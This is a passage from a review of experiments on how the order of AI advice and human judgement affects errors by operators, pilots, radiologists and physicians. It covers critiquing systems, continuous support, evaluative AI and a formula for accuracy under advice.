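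The second experiment was larger and was designed to remove some of the doubt. In it, 260 Spanish-speaking participants from several countries judged nine cases, three of which the AI got wrong. The testimonies were less ambiguous, and participants now gave their own judgement of the probability of guilt on a scale from 0 to 100. When the testimonies suggested innocence and the AI suggested guilt, people who had not yet seen the AI's assessment gave an average of 18, and people who had seen it gave an average of 28. When the testimonies suggested guilt and the AI suggested innocence, the averages were 80 and 71 respectively. The wrong assessments again shifted people's judgements towards the AI's, though modestly.

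The order again made almost no difference once both groups had seen the AI's assessment. Among those who judged first, 31% were right on all three misleading cases, compared with 30% of those who saw the AI first. In the judge-first group, 21% went along with the AI at least once, compared with 24% in the AI-first group. Anyone who argues for judging first has to explain this result, and the sample was big enough to make a large undetected benefit unlikely for this task and interface.

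### Why earlier experiments looked better

Agudo's team describes two earlier studies that found more support for judging first. In one, Green and Chen (2019) asked people to estimate, from 0 to 100, how likely defendants were to miss their court date or be arrested again before trial. The algorithm that advised them was sometimes wrong. People were most accurate when they gave an estimate, saw the algorithm's and then gave another. They were less accurate when they saw the algorithm's estimate first or had no algorithm.

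Buçinca and colleagues (2021) used a lower-stakes task, in which participants had to find the ingredient with the most carbohydrate in a picture of a meal and replace it with something similar. When the AI was wrong, people who had decided before seeing its answer performed better and followed it less often than people who saw its answer from the start. They called the initial decision a cognitive forcing function, a step that interrupts quick, intuitive acceptance and makes a person think analytically. Deciding first reduced overreliance but did not eliminate it.

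The disagreement with Agudo's results may be partly due to the final question in the experiments. Agudo and colleagues asked people who had judged first whether to confirm or modify the AI's assessment, rather than whether to change their own. This made the AI's answer the starting point again and gave no special weight to the participant's own answer, which had usually been better. Agudo and colleagues chose this format because some public agencies use it. They based it on RisCanvi, a system that estimates the risk that prisoners in Catalonia will reoffend. Officials there reportedly depart from its estimate only 3.2% of the time.

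If that explanation is right, the interface must not only record the operator's judgement but also keep the operator's plan as the default, so that the operator has to act to replace it. The what-if probe in air traffic control comes closer to this because it starts from the controller's own plan. None of these experiments compared the two defaults, so the explanation is only a guess, but it would be easy to test.

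None of these participants was an expert at the task or was controlling anything. Expertise might help operators hold on to a correct first judgement, but *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, by Vinas, Blanco and Matute, gives some reason for caution. It found that physicians, too, struggle to learn from evidence that contradicts an AI's suggestions. This finding is about learning and does not compare advice given before a judgement with advice given after it. Direct comparisons of the two among clinicians have produced mixed results.

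Agudo's team still favoured having the human judge first, with the AI offering a second opinion, partly because the two answers can then be compared. They wanted a human auditor or committee to settle the discrepancies. The comparison is useful even if the operator's final answer doesn't improve. If a controller records a left turn and the software recommends a right turn, at least one of them has missed something or weighed it differently, and a supervisor or a second controller can look again. If the controller sees the right turn first and agrees, there is no discrepancy to find. A control room that can call on a second person might therefore gain more from having the operator judge first than the participants in Agudo's experiments, who worked alone.

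### Comments on the operator's own plan

Critiquing extends the idea of a second opinion. A critiquing system, or critic, takes the problem and the operator's own solution, which may be unfinished, and returns comments on that solution. The what-if probe is a simple critic. Because a critic can't respond until the operator proposes something, the operator judges first, and no separate step is needed to record that judgement.

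A critic can be useful with less knowledge than a system that recommends complete solutions. To recommend a good route from Cheyenne to San Antonio, software needs to account for fuel, turbulence, the uncertainty of the forecast and conditions at the destination. To comment on a pilot's route, it may need only a rule that flags any leg passing too close to a growing storm. Layton's team proposed roughly that kind of alert, which would have flagged the eastern route whether the pilot or the computer had proposed it.

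The best-known test of critiquing took place in blood banks. Before some transfusions, laboratory staff must identify the antibodies in a patient's blood, because those antibodies could attack the donor's blood. They rule out candidates from a pattern of test reactions, and they can easily rule out the wrong one. Guerlain, Smith and colleagues (1995), in *The antibody identification assistant (AIDA)*, gave one group of medical technologists a critiquing system for this task and another group no decision support. Across four cases, the group with the critic misdiagnosed significantly less often. If the critic had made no difference, the probability of a gap this large would have been below five in a million.

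That is a much clearer result than anything in the flight-planning or courtroom experiments, and it came from people doing their own job. But it doesn't settle whether the operator should judge before seeing the advice, because the control group had no help at all. The improvement could have come from the knowledge in the system, and a system that displayed its answer at the start might have done as well on the same cases. A blood sample also stays the same while the technologist thinks about it, whereas traffic keeps changing while the operator thinks.

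The result does weaken one argument against late advice. The prescribing alerts that Hayward's team recorded also commented on a person's own choice, but they changed no prescriptions. The technologists evidently did change their answers, or avoided errors they would otherwise have made. One likely reason is that a technologist at a bench, unlike a prescriber, doesn't have to reopen an agreement with a patient. The relevance of the comments must matter as well. Operators have a reason to read the next comment if comments appear only when something is wrong, but not if the critic flags half of all plans.

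Critiquing leaves the operator's search for a solution intact, but a critic with incomplete knowledge can still mislead the operator in two ways. If it has no rule for a particular fault, it gives no warning, and the operator may take that for approval. That would be an error of omission, which is hard to notice because no wrong advice appeared. If the critic applies a rule where it doesn't belong, it may criticize a good plan, and the operator may then abandon it. Agudo's participants were in much the same position when they had judged correctly and then saw a wrong second opinion, and many of them abandoned the right answer.

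A designer can limit the second problem by having the critic show the reason for its warning. A pilot who sees only "Route not recommended" must either trust the software or ignore it. If the warning adds that the route passes eight miles from a storm moving towards it, the pilot can check this against the map and reject the warning if the storm has turned.

### What judging first costs

The most common practical complaint is that people dislike the added step. Buçinca's participants gave their lowest ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance the most. Control-room staff might dislike the step even more, since they would face it dozens of times a shift, often when the answer was obvious and the recommendation was right. They could also easily get around it by entering anything to unlock the recommendation, and the record would then contain a judgement that nobody had made.

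A step that prevents serious errors is worth keeping even if operators dislike it, and pilots already put up with checklists. But the complaint is a good reason to build the judgement into work that the operator has to do anyway. In Layton's study, for example, pilots in the sketching group made their plans by drawing the route. Pilots in the study were enthusiastic about the tool in general, and one said that "you'd have to kill guys to get them off of it". The published comments aren't separated by version of the tool, so they don't show whether the sketching group minded the extra work.

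The other, more serious objection is that operators who must judge before they see the recommendation get no help from it during the part of the task where they may need it most. In the same flight-planning study, winds made the route north of the storm faster on the flight from Oakland to Joliet. Four of the ten sketchers went south, and three of the sketchers had not looked at the winds. Their routes took about eight minutes longer and used about 3% more fuel. Every pilot in the automatic group took the northern route. The recommendation helped pilots avoid an error that came from having too many possible routes and too much data to look through.

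Agudo's first experiment suggests a similar drawback. When the AI was right, 63% of the people who had seen its assessment judged both cases correctly, compared with 35% of those who had not. The second experiment did not reproduce the difference. As with the errors, the first result compares people who have seen the AI's answer with people who have yet to see it. Those who judge first still benefit from good advice afterwards if they are willing to change their minds and have time to do so.

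How much the objection matters depends on how often the advice is right and how bad the errors are on each side. In Layton's study, the sketchers mostly lost fuel and minutes, while some of the automatic group risked flying between two severe storms. An airline might well accept a little wasted fuel on many flights to avoid one such route. If the system is highly reliable and the consequences of error are mild, a designer could reasonably show the advice first.

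The objection also assumes that help means a recommendation. The sketchers had no recommended route, but they had the weather map, the forecast, and an immediate calculation of fuel and arrival time for anything they drew. The problem on the Joliet flight was that the winds were on a separate display, which some of them never opened. Layton and colleagues also found that a number of pilots could not interpret the wind charts. They suggested putting related data on one display and alerting pilots when they had not seen something important. A display that marked the headwind along a southern route as the pilot drew it would have solved the problem while leaving the choice of route to the pilot.

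## The case for supporting the operator's assessment throughout

Supporters of continuous support want more software that helps operators while they are still forming a judgement. For example, a display can mark the headwind along a route as the pilot draws it, without telling the pilot where to fly. This help fits neither the advice-first nor the judgement-first order. Supporters think both sides of the debate about order wrongly assume that the software will deliver a finished answer, which can help only at the end of a decision.

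A controller has to detect and assess a conflict before considering a turn, and much of the work is in those earlier steps. If the system recommends a turn at the start, the controller still has to do that work to check the recommendation. If the system waits until the controller has reached a judgement, the controller has done the work without help. Zhang, Feger and colleagues (2024) raise this objection in *Beyond Recommendations* to systems that require an initial decision.

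Zhang's team distinguish forward from backward reasoning. An operator reasoning forward collects facts about the situation, works out the options and chooses one. An operator reasoning backward starts from a proposed answer and looks for reasons to accept or reject it. Suppose a set of points fails outside a station, and the software proposes holding one train at the previous stop. A dispatcher reasoning backward confirms that the platform there is free and holds the train. A dispatcher who is just as careful but reasons forward asks which trains are heading for the fault and where each could wait, and may notice that one of them carries the crew for a later service.

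### Four versions of a diversion aid

Zhang's team tested the idea in a flight simulator with 32 professional pilots from four German airlines. The pilots had a median of 2,500 flight hours, and all but two were first officers. Each had to divert three flights, which means choosing another airport when a flight can't reach its destination. Diversions suit continuous support because pilots start thinking about them before anything goes wrong, keeping track of nearby airports and having a fallback in mind.

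Eight pilots used each version of the aid. Every version had a map and a table listing the weather, runway, flying time and remaining fuel for the surrounding airports. In the baseline version, the table appeared only once an emergency had begun, with no AI support. The recommendation version also appeared only then, but it ranked the airports and marked up to three as recommended. The continuous-support version was on throughout the flight and highlighted possible problems, such as a wet runway, in yellow or red. In an emergency it adjusted the highlights (for example, a crosswind matters more with one engine) but never recommended an airport. The last version showed highlights in normal flight and recommended airports in an emergency.

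In the first two emergencies, the pilots' choices hardly differed between versions. After an engine failure on the way from Geneva to London, 30 of the 32 pilots chose Paris Charles de Gaulle. When a passenger had a suspected heart attack over the sea north of Tenerife, 31 chose Casablanca. In each case, the software favoured the airport that most pilots chose.

The researchers deliberately made the software's recommendation flawed in the third emergency. A power cut closed Hamburg airport about an hour before landing, and the software recommended Hanover, the usual alternative. But it ignored traffic, and other flights bound for Hamburg would be heading for Hanover too. Pilots who asked about traffic learned that Hanover was running out of room, so the researchers counted choosing Hanover as overreliance only if the pilot had not considered the traffic.

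| Version | Support before the emergency | Support in the emergency | Chose Hanover | Avoided Hanover because of traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | None | Table only | 1 of 8 | 5 of 8 |
| Recommendations | None | Recommended airports and highlights | 6 of 8 | 2 of 8 |
| Continuous support | Table with highlights | Adjusted highlights | 4 of 8 | 3 of 8 |
| Both | Table with highlights | Recommended airports and highlights | 3 of 8 | 5 of 8 |

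Pilots with recommendations were six times as likely to choose Hanover as pilots with the baseline version (95% confidence interval 0.92 to 39). The ratio was 4 for continuous support (0.56 to 28) and 3 for the combination (0.39 to 23). These intervals are wide because each group had only eight pilots. Only the recommendation version was significantly worse than the baseline.

That is fair evidence that recommendations alone did harm in this scenario. The case for continuous support also depends on it working better than recommendations, and the evidence for that is much weaker. Under a two-sided version of the exact test that Zhang's team used, if the versions made no difference, a gap at least as wide as six pilots against four would occur about 60% of the time, and one at least as wide as six against three about 30% of the time.

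The fewest pilots chose Hanover when they had no AI, which also counts against continuous support. But the baseline pilots were partly lucky. Of the seven who avoided Hanover, only five thought of the traffic, and the other two preferred Berlin because it was closer. Five pilots with the combined version also thought of the traffic, as did two in the recommendation group, both of whom were among the three who had ignored the recommendations and worked out their own options. This fits the claim that reasoning forward helps people notice what the software has left out, although pilots who ignore recommendations may be more independent to begin with.

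As in the earlier flight-planning study, the bad advice came last, after two sensible recommendations that may have earned the software some trust.

### Hints that steer

The continuous-support version never recommended Hanover, yet half the pilots who used it went there. This was probably partly because the software marked slightly wet runways at Berlin and several other airports in red. Baseline pilots saw the same runway reports without the colour and either dismissed them in a few words or didn't mention them. Many pilots who saw the red found it hard to ignore, even though they considered the runways safe. One, who looked more favourably on Hanover as a result, said, "To me, red is always intuitively, it doesn't look so good."

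A display can push an operator towards an action without naming it. If a control-room screen marks every option but one in red, the operator has in effect received a recommendation, but may not think to check it because it isn't labelled as one. Setting the threshold for a warning colour therefore involves some of the same judgement as choosing what to recommend.

### What preparation did to decision times

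Zhang's team had expected recommendations to produce faster decisions than continuous support, but they didn't. After the engine failure, pilots given recommendations decided 85 seconds sooner than the baseline group, those given continuous support 99 seconds sooner, and those given both 119 seconds sooner. The differences among the three AI versions were small enough to be due to chance.

In the medical emergency, pilots with both kinds of help decided 82 seconds sooner than those with recommendations alone. This result is less certain, since the interval runs from 6 seconds slower to 170 seconds faster. The pilots' comments suggest why the effect might be real. Many of those with the combined version had already picked out Casablanca in case something urgent happened, and six of the eight used the recommendation to confirm a choice they had in mind. Pilots who had only the recommendation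 had to start checking it when it appeared. Continuous support alone brought no clear gain in speed, perhaps because any pilot could find the nearest airport quickly. When Hamburg closed, there was no hurry, and decision times were similar in all four groups.

These times start when the pilot called up the aid or switched it to emergency mode, so they exclude any attention the pilots had already given to preparation. That is reasonable if the pilots had attention to spare in normal flight, but a controller with a full sector may not have any to spare.

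The results carry over best to decisions that take minutes and depend on facts from many places, such as rerouting power or trains. Even for aviation, the study conditions differ from airline practice, because the participants worked alone and an airliner has two pilots who can question each other.

### Evidence for and against each option

Continuous support in the diversion aid mainly helped pilots gather information. *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (Miller, 2023) proposes a related approach, called evaluative AI, to help people compare options. The software presents evidence for and against several options and leaves the choice to the person, usually without recommending one.

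Miller explains the case for supporting the operator's assessment with two imaginary friends. Bluster always gives you an opinion about the right decision, even when unsure, and then defends it. Prudence asks what you are thinking of doing and gives you the evidence for and against it, then does the same for any alternative you raise. When Miller described them in a talk, only three of the more than 100 people in the audience preferred Bluster. Their preferences don't measure which friend leads to better decisions.

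The more serious argument is that recommendations interrupt the way experts decide. According to research that Miller cites, experts use intuition to narrow the possibilities to a few, then examine these one at a time, and good experts look for evidence against each as well as for it. A recommendation fixes their attention on one possibility. If they disagree with it, they get little further help, because the explanation covers only the reasons for the recommended answer. Like the critiquing systems that blood-bank technologists used, evaluative AI can comment on the user's own solution, but it can also compare options before the user has settled on one.

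One way to measure the evidence is to ask how much more likely a fact would be if a given hypothesis were true:

weight of evidence = log [P(fact, if the hypothesis is true) ÷ P(fact, if it is false)]

Suppose 60% of cheap houses are old, but only 20% of other houses are. The ratio is 3, and its logarithm, the weight, is positive, so being old is evidence that a house is cheap. A negative weight counts against the hypothesis, and a weight of zero counts neither way. If the facts are independent, the software can add their weights to get a total for each hypothesis.

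*Towards the New XAI* (Le, Miller and colleagues, 2024) used this measure in experiments where members of the public judged whether a house would sell for a low, medium or high price. One group saw the software's prediction and the evidence behind it, while another saw the evidence for and against all three prices but no prediction. The second group judged prices more accurately and relied less on wrong predictions, but was slightly more likely to go against correct ones.

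This is the most direct support for evaluative AI, but the participants had no special expertise and no deadline. Those who saw evidence for every price also focused more on that evidence and less on their own background knowledge. At Hanover, the software lacked the fact that mattered, and pilots could get it only from their own knowledge of what happens when a large airport closes. A list of evidence that looks complete might make an operator less likely to ask what is missing.

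Evaluative AI is also still more of a research programme than a settled method. *Towards an Argumentative Foundation for Evaluative AI* (Yin, Miller and colleagues, 2026) proposes a formal basis for it, in which several models could supply arguments for competing hypotheses.

### Switching plans for the Dutch grid

One control room already uses this idea. TenneT, which runs the high-voltage grid in the Netherlands, uses a tool called GridOptions to manage congestion, which occurs when lines can't carry all the power that needs to flow. Operators can relieve an overloaded line by switching connections in a substation so that power takes another path. This is cheap compared with ordering power stations to change their output, but each switch alters flows elsewhere in ways that take time to calculate.

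GridOptions searches for switching plans up to 24 hours ahead. It looks for good plans that differ from one another rather than a single best plan, so the operator might compare one that removes more of the overload with another that needs fewer switching actions. In *Designing for Human-AI Teaming in Power System Control Room Decision Support*, Koster, Viebahn and Niforatos (2026) describe this as providing evidence for and against possible options. They say it reduces both overreliance and underreliance, but they do not compare it with a version that shows one plan, and two of them work for TenneT.

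The plans themselves seem useful. According to *Graph Neural Networks for Transmission Grid Topology Control* (2025), use of the tool has shown that even simple switching strategies could reduce line congestion by 10 to 20%. That figure doesn't measure how well operators choose among the plans.

GridOptions applies only part of Miller's idea. It gives the operator several finished plans, and information flows only from the software to the operator. In the next version that Koster's team propose, an operator who likes one substation change could keep it and ask for new plans built around it, which would be much closer to Prudence.

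### Options to consider and options to avoid

Two studies of physicians treating sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, give a better idea of what happens when software names several options. Physicians give fluids and drugs called vasopressors to raise the patient's blood pressure, and sometimes diuretics later to remove excess fluid. They keep adjusting the treatment as the patient responds, so their work resembles process control more than a single diagnosis does.

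*Intelligent Reasoning Cues* (Sivaraman, Tong and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which 25 physicians thought aloud while deciding on treatment for four difficult cases with different kinds of AI information. In one case, every AI display mentioned diuretics. Twelve of the 19 physicians who saw a display considered giving diuretics, compared with one of the six who had no AI. Nine of the twelve went on to give them. Merely mentioning an option can evidently bring it to mind. The study didn't measure whether the resulting decisions were better.

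Another display pointed out unusual facts about the patient but made no recommendations. It flagged a history of heart-valve disease in one woman, although her latest scan showed no problem. Four of the five physicians who saw this looked for further evidence to resolve the contradiction and decided she could tolerate more fluid. Advocates of continuous support have this kind of help in mind, since it changed the physicians' assessment and the treatment followed from that. Even so, physicians said they would want such prompts only after forming their own first impression.

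The larger study, *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026), measured the quality of the decisions. The researchers randomly assigned 228 US critical care physicians to one of three kinds of advice. Each physician chose treatments for four to six complex cases, one of them without AI. A panel of five specialists had already rated every possible treatment, and the researchers counted the top-rated ones as optimal.

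| What the physician saw | Chose an optimal treatment | Would have done so by always following the advice |
|---|---|---|
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Two or three options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| One to three options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |
| No AI | 47.1% | – |

Physicians did best with a single recommendation, even though it was usually not optimal. The researchers had expected less prescriptive advice to leave physicians more room for their own reasoning. The improvement with one recommendation was statistically significant compared with options to avoid, but not compared with options to consider or no AI, so the single recommendation may have been no better than leaving physicians alone.

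Physicians seem to have used the single recommendation as something to improve on. When it was poor, they often chose a similar treatment, for instance by accepting the proposed fluids but changing the vasopressors. When given several options, they were more likely to pick one of them, whether the options were good or bad. When the software wrongly advised against good treatments, physicians chose those treatments in only 4.1% of decisions, compared with 15.5% without AI.

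These results are evidence against the assumption that a list of options, like the one GridOptions gives operators, protects people from bad advice. They are weaker evidence against continuous support, because none of the formats helped physicians assess the patient or test a treatment of their own. The adjustments also depended on having a similar treatment to switch to. A grid operator can cut a generator's output by two megawatts instead of three, but if an aircraft needs to turn right, a controller can't correct advice to turn left by choosing a smaller left turn.

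### More to read, and less direction in an emergency

The most obvious objection to continuous support is that it gives operators more to read. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025), a clinical case study, acknowledges that evaluative AI takes more mental effort and that decision-makers may prefer a simple recommendation. In the sepsis experiment, some physicians found conflicting options with similar levels of confidence confusing, and 23 of those shown what to avoid said they would rather see what to do. Miller's audience might also have preferred a simple recommendation if they had had a patient waiting.

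Control rooms already have many displays. *Advancing Power Grid Decision-Making* (Koster, 2025) describes TenneT's operators searching through scattered tools for the information they need, and GridOptions is one more separate tool. But continuous support can reduce the reading if it replaces several sources with one. Thirty of the 32 pilots in the diversion study said the aid's greatest benefit was a quick overview of information they normally have to collect from different places. The baseline version provided this overview without any AI. Six pilots still found the table overwhelming, and several suggested hiding airports that were plainly unsuitable or weather that was normal. Workload measurements are needed to tell whether total effort goes up or down, because counting items on a screen won't settle it.

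Another objection is that operators need direction in an emergency, and evidence for and against five options doesn't provide it. Miller largely concedes this by reserving evaluative AI for infrequent decisions with time to explore. Koster and colleagues came to a similar view after listening to TenneT's operators think aloud. As an event approaches, forecasts become more certain but time runs short. Koster and colleagues would therefore have the software help operators explore several scenarios a day ahead, with plans for each. Later it would help them build a set of plans to adopt in stages, and in real time the aim would be a single plan. When a line fails unexpectedly, the operator would tell the software which region to search, give it less than five minutes, and choose from the results.

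Continuous support can still include a recommendation at that point. The pilots who were fastest in the medical emergency had both, and the recommendation helped them largely because they already knew the surroundings. Seventeen pilots found recommendations helpful or wanted them added, and eleven rejected them or found them unhelpful, but all the pilots accepted the hints.

### Preparing for the wrong emergency

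Preparation helps only if the emergency resembles the one the operator prepared for. In the diversion study, it helped in one of three scenarios. After the engine failure, pilots spent several minutes securing the engine, and by then the aircraft had moved and they had to reorient themselves. When Hamburg closed, pilots needed a convenient airport near it, but most had prepared for an emergency that required a quick landing, so most of what they had worked out was irrelevant.

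Operators can partly remedy this by preparing for more than one future. In an example from Koster's team, two weather forecasts imply congestion in different places, and the operator asks the software to test each forecast's plans against the other forecast. A plan that works for both is worth having, even if it is not the best for either. But this covers only the futures somebody has anticipated, which may not include an unplanned outage.

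Zhang and colleagues found that pilots tended to return to reasoning backward from the recommendation after such a disruption. Having just used the alternative, some of the pilots suggested judgement-first order, with the recommendation withheld until they had reached their own decision. One compared this to a captain who keeps quiet until the first officer has given an opinion, so that each can catch the other's mistakes. Continuous support can make the order of advice and judgement matter less while the operator's picture of the situation is up to date, but a designer who adds recommendations still has to choose an order for the times when that picture is out of date.

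## Which order yields fewer errors when the AI can be wrong

Choosing between the two orders largely means choosing between more overreliance and more underreliance. Experiments with lay participants have not settled which causes more errors. Two experiments with medical professionals should be more informative because the participants knew the work, but the two experiments' results appear to conflict.

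### Radiologists who rarely changed their answers

In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) tested 19 veterinary radiologists at Mars, a pet healthcare company. Each radiologist decided which of 33 possible findings were present in each of 40 X-ray images of dogs. An AI system gave its confidence that each finding was present and put a red triangle beside those it rated at 60% or more. Eleven radiologists saw this output together with the image. The other eight recorded provisional answers before clicking a button to see the output, and could then revise them. The researchers counted a finding as present if at least half of an earlier panel of 10 to 13 radiologists had reported it.

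| Measure | AI output shown with the image | AI output shown after provisional answers |
|---|---|---|
| Final answers that agreed with the AI | 91% | 89% |
| Accuracy, all findings | 91% | 90% |
| Accuracy on less disputed findings, AI right | 96% | 94% |
| Accuracy on less disputed findings, AI wrong | 62% | 66% |
| Wanted a second opinion on findings they reported but the AI did not flag | 11% | 6% |
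| Images on which they found the AI useful | 36% | 17% |

The difference in agreement was statistically significant, but the difference in overall accuracy was not. The AI alone was 94% accurate. High accuracy was easy to reach because only about 7% of the possible findings were present, so a radiologist who answered "no" every time would have scored 93%. The effect of order is clearer in the flagged findings. Radiologists who saw the flags at once reported 71% of the flagged findings, compared with 65% for those who judged first.

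Those who judged first hardly used the AI. They changed 70 of their 10,560 answers, which was about 5% of the answers on which they and the AI had disagreed. Judging first did not appear to take longer overall. The two groups' average times per image differed by only two seconds, but individuals varied so much that a real difference could have gone unnoticed.

Seeing the AI's advice first made almost no difference for critical findings, those that needed immediate care, which is encouraging for control work. Radiologists reported 67% of the flagged critical findings when they saw the AI first and 65% when they judged first. For non-critical findings, the figures were 76% and 65%. Radiologists may have looked harder when more was at stake. The researchers thought of this comparison only after seeing their results, so it needs repeating.

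The radiologists who judged first were less inclined to seek a second opinion when they disagreed with the AI, which counts against the argument that judging first exposes disagreements for a colleague to settle. When they reported a critical finding that the AI had not flagged, they wanted a second opinion 9% of the time, compared with 22% for those who saw the AI first. These figures are uncertain because requests were rare and some participants never made one. Still, if disagreements in a control room are meant to get a second look, the system should probably trigger it automatically.

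### Physicians who did better with later advice

In *Designing AI-Based Work Processes*, Yin, Ngiam and colleagues (2025) had physicians think aloud while diagnosing patients. Some received the AI's advice with the clinical information, some received it after making an initial diagnosis, and some had no AI. Those who received the advice after an initial diagnosis did best, and those without AI did worst.

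The researchers' explanation is that physicians who judged first went through the clinical information more thoroughly and engaged more actively with the AI's reasons. They were better at telling right advice from wrong, and they gained more from good advice that contradicted their initial diagnosis. The radiologists in Fogliato's study had mostly ignored such contradictions.

Changing an answer is much easier when something specific shows what was wrong with it. The radiologists had just answered 33 questions about an image and would have had to reopen some of them because of an unexplained percentage and red triangle. Physicians in Yin's experiment had a diagnosis to reconsider and could compare it with the AI's reasoning.

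Two other experiments fit this explanation and indicate that professionals can revise a good deal after judging first. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues) reports a trial with 70 physicians, using a language model that compared its answers with the physician's and criticised both. Among physicians who had judged first, scores for the final diagnosis and next steps then rose in 36% of cases and fell in 8%. In *Human–AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (Huang, Ling and colleagues, 2026), five junior endocrinologists corrected between 35% and 47% of the diagnoses they had got wrong after seeing the output of a system that reasons from medical literature.

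But giving reasons does not reliably improve how people use advice. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) reanalysed 16 experimental conditions in which an AI explained its answers, and found no clear pattern of people getting better at telling right advice from wrong. Yin's physicians were also thinking aloud, which may have encouraged them to engage with the AI's reasons more than they would on an ordinary shift.

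Case difficulty could also explain some of the conflict. *The Devil's Advocate* describes an experiment in which 30 experienced rehabilitation physicians diagnosed swallowing disorders from video in both orders. Judging first helped with cases of medium difficulty but could make performance worse on difficult ones. The researchers think being contradicted after making a diagnosis threatened the physicians' sense of themselves as experts. Fogliato's participants may have reacted the same way, because the team deliberately chose many images on which radiologists disagreed. But they were no more reluctant to revise difficult findings than easy ones, which counts against this explanation.

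The wider evidence does not consistently favour one order either. In Everett's trial, physicians who saw the AI first scored 85% overall and those who judged first scored 82%, a difference that could be due to chance. Those who saw the AI first did significantly better on the final diagnosis and next steps, by about nine percentage points. *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* cites a meta-analysis of 52 healthcare studies in which reviewing the AI's output alongside one's own assessment worked better than a sequential hand-off. However, a hand-off need not include a chance to revise, so that result applies only partly to judging first.

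### How the AI's accuracy changes the answer

Some of these results make more sense once the AI's accuracy is taken into account. In Everett's trial, the AI alone averaged 87% and unaided physicians averaged 75%, so an order that made physicians follow the AI more often was likely to help them. Berger and colleagues give a formula for the accuracy of a person who receives advice:

accuracy = pH·pAI + pH(1 − pAI)(1 − FAR) + (1 − pH)·pAI·HR

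pH is the person's accuracy without advice, and pAI is the AI's accuracy. The hit rate (HR) is how often the person takes correct advice when their own answer is wrong. The false alarm rate (FAR) is how often they take wrong advice when their own answer is right.

The first term covers cases where the person and the AI are both right. The second covers cases where the person is right, the AI is wrong and the person rejects its advice. The third covers cases where the person is wrong, the AI is right and the person accepts the correction. If both are wrong, the formula counts the final answer as wrong.

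Suppose, using invented numbers, that an operator is right 80% of the time without advice. When the operator judges before seeing the advice, they accept 40% of the AI's right corrections and 10% of its wrong ones. When the advice comes first, they accept 80% of the right corrections and 50% of the wrong ones.

| | AI right 90% of the time | AI right 70% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Judgement-first (HR 0.40, FAR 0.10) | 0.720 + 0.072 + 0.072 = 0.864 | 0.560 + 0.216 + 0.056 = 0.832 |
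| Advice-first (HR 0.80, FAR 0.50) | 0.720 + 0.040 + 0.144 = 0.904 | 0.560 + 0.120 + 0.112 = 0.792 |

For an operator who behaves the same way throughout, seeing the advice first yields fewer errors if the AI is good, while judging first yields fewer if it is poor. With the poor AI, an operator who sees the advice first makes slightly more errors than one with no advice. With the good AI, an operator who judges first makes fewer errors than one with no advice, but more than the AI alone.

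The reversal follows from a simple rule. Write ΔHR and ΔFAR for the amounts by which the two shares rise when the advice comes first. The change in accuracy is

(1 − pH)·pAI·ΔHR − pH(1 − pAI)·ΔFAR

If both shares rise by the same amount, Δ, the expression simplifies to

Δ(pAI − pH)

If the shares rise equally, advice-first order yields fewer errors exactly when the AI is more accurate than the unaided operator. In the example, both shares rise by 0.40 and the accuracies differ by 0.10, so the gap in each column is four points.

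The rule also explains why Fogliato's team found so little difference in accuracy. The radiologists who judged first changed almost nothing and ended up 90% accurate, while the AI was 94% accurate. With a four-point gap, even a rise of 0.40 in both shares would have improved accuracy by only 1.6 points, too little for an experiment with 19 people to detect.

Yin's result does not meet the rule's condition that the two shares move together. Judging first seems to have made physicians more willing to take right advice and less willing to take wrong advice. If that happens, judging first yields fewer errors however accurate the AI is. In the example, an operator who judged first and took 80% of the right corrections but only 10% of the wrong ones would reach an accuracy of 0.936 with the good AI, versus 0.904 for advice-first.

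Berger and colleagues measure this ability to tell right advice from wrong separately from the general willingness to take advice. They borrow the measure from signal detection theory:

d′ = z(HR) − z(FAR)

where z converts a share into a position on the normal curve. A person who takes right and wrong advice equally often has a d′ of zero. The invented operator has a d′ of 1.03 when judging first and 0.84 with the advice first. These are fairly close, so the order mainly changes how willing the operator is to follow the AI. The radiologists' results look much like this. The physicians in *Designing AI-Based Work Processes* seem to have become more discerning. Whether operators would do the same is the most useful thing a simulator study could find out, because the answer would settle whether the choice of order depends on the AI's accuracy at all.

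In one breast screening study, a human check did not fully make up for a weaker first opinion from an AI. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* describes a procedure in which a second reader makes the final decision after a first reader has assessed the mammogram. As first readers, the AI was 74.0% accurate and radiologists averaged 84.5%. Final decisions were 80.8% accurate after the AI's reading and 85.0% after a radiologist's. Because the study compares two sources of early advice, it cannot show that the second readers would have done better by judging first.

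In a control room, it is hard to know which accuracy to put into the formula. An advisory system may be right more often than operators on an ordinary day but less often when equipment is out of service or a storm is approaching. Its average accuracy would then favour showing the advice first, while its accuracy in unusual cases, which may be the dangerous ones, would favour letting the operator judge first. Fogliato's team suggested letting the order depend on the AI's confidence, which would help only if that confidence is lower in the cases the system handles badly.

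### What the example assumes

The formula treats every decision as a choice between two answers, such as whether a finding is present or absent. But a controller can turn an aircraft by any number of degrees, change its level or wait. The formula therefore omits two possible results of disagreement with the AI. The controller may find a third plan that is better than both the AI's and their own, as some of the physicians treating sepsis did, or may settle on a poor compromise.

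It also assumes that the operator and the AI make their errors independently, which is doubtful because they share sensors and forecasts. In the example with the good AI, independence means that both are wrong in 2% of cases. If both are wrong in 8% instead, with the same individual accuracies, the totals fall to 0.846 for judgement-first and 0.886 for advice-first, because there are fewer cases in which one could correct the other. The gap is still four points. Shared errors therefore make advice less valuable in both orders, but they do not change the rule for equal rises.

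The better order can change when some errors do more harm than others. In 1,000 decisions with the good AI, showing the advice first produces 72 more successful corrections than having the operator judge first, but also 32 more cases in which the advice leads the operator to abandon a right answer. That is 40 fewer errors overall. But suppose the missed corrections would mostly have meant longer routes or extra fuel, while the wrong advice could overload a second power line. If following wrong advice does more than 2.25 times as much harm as missing a correction, judging first is better, even though the AI is more accurate than the operator.

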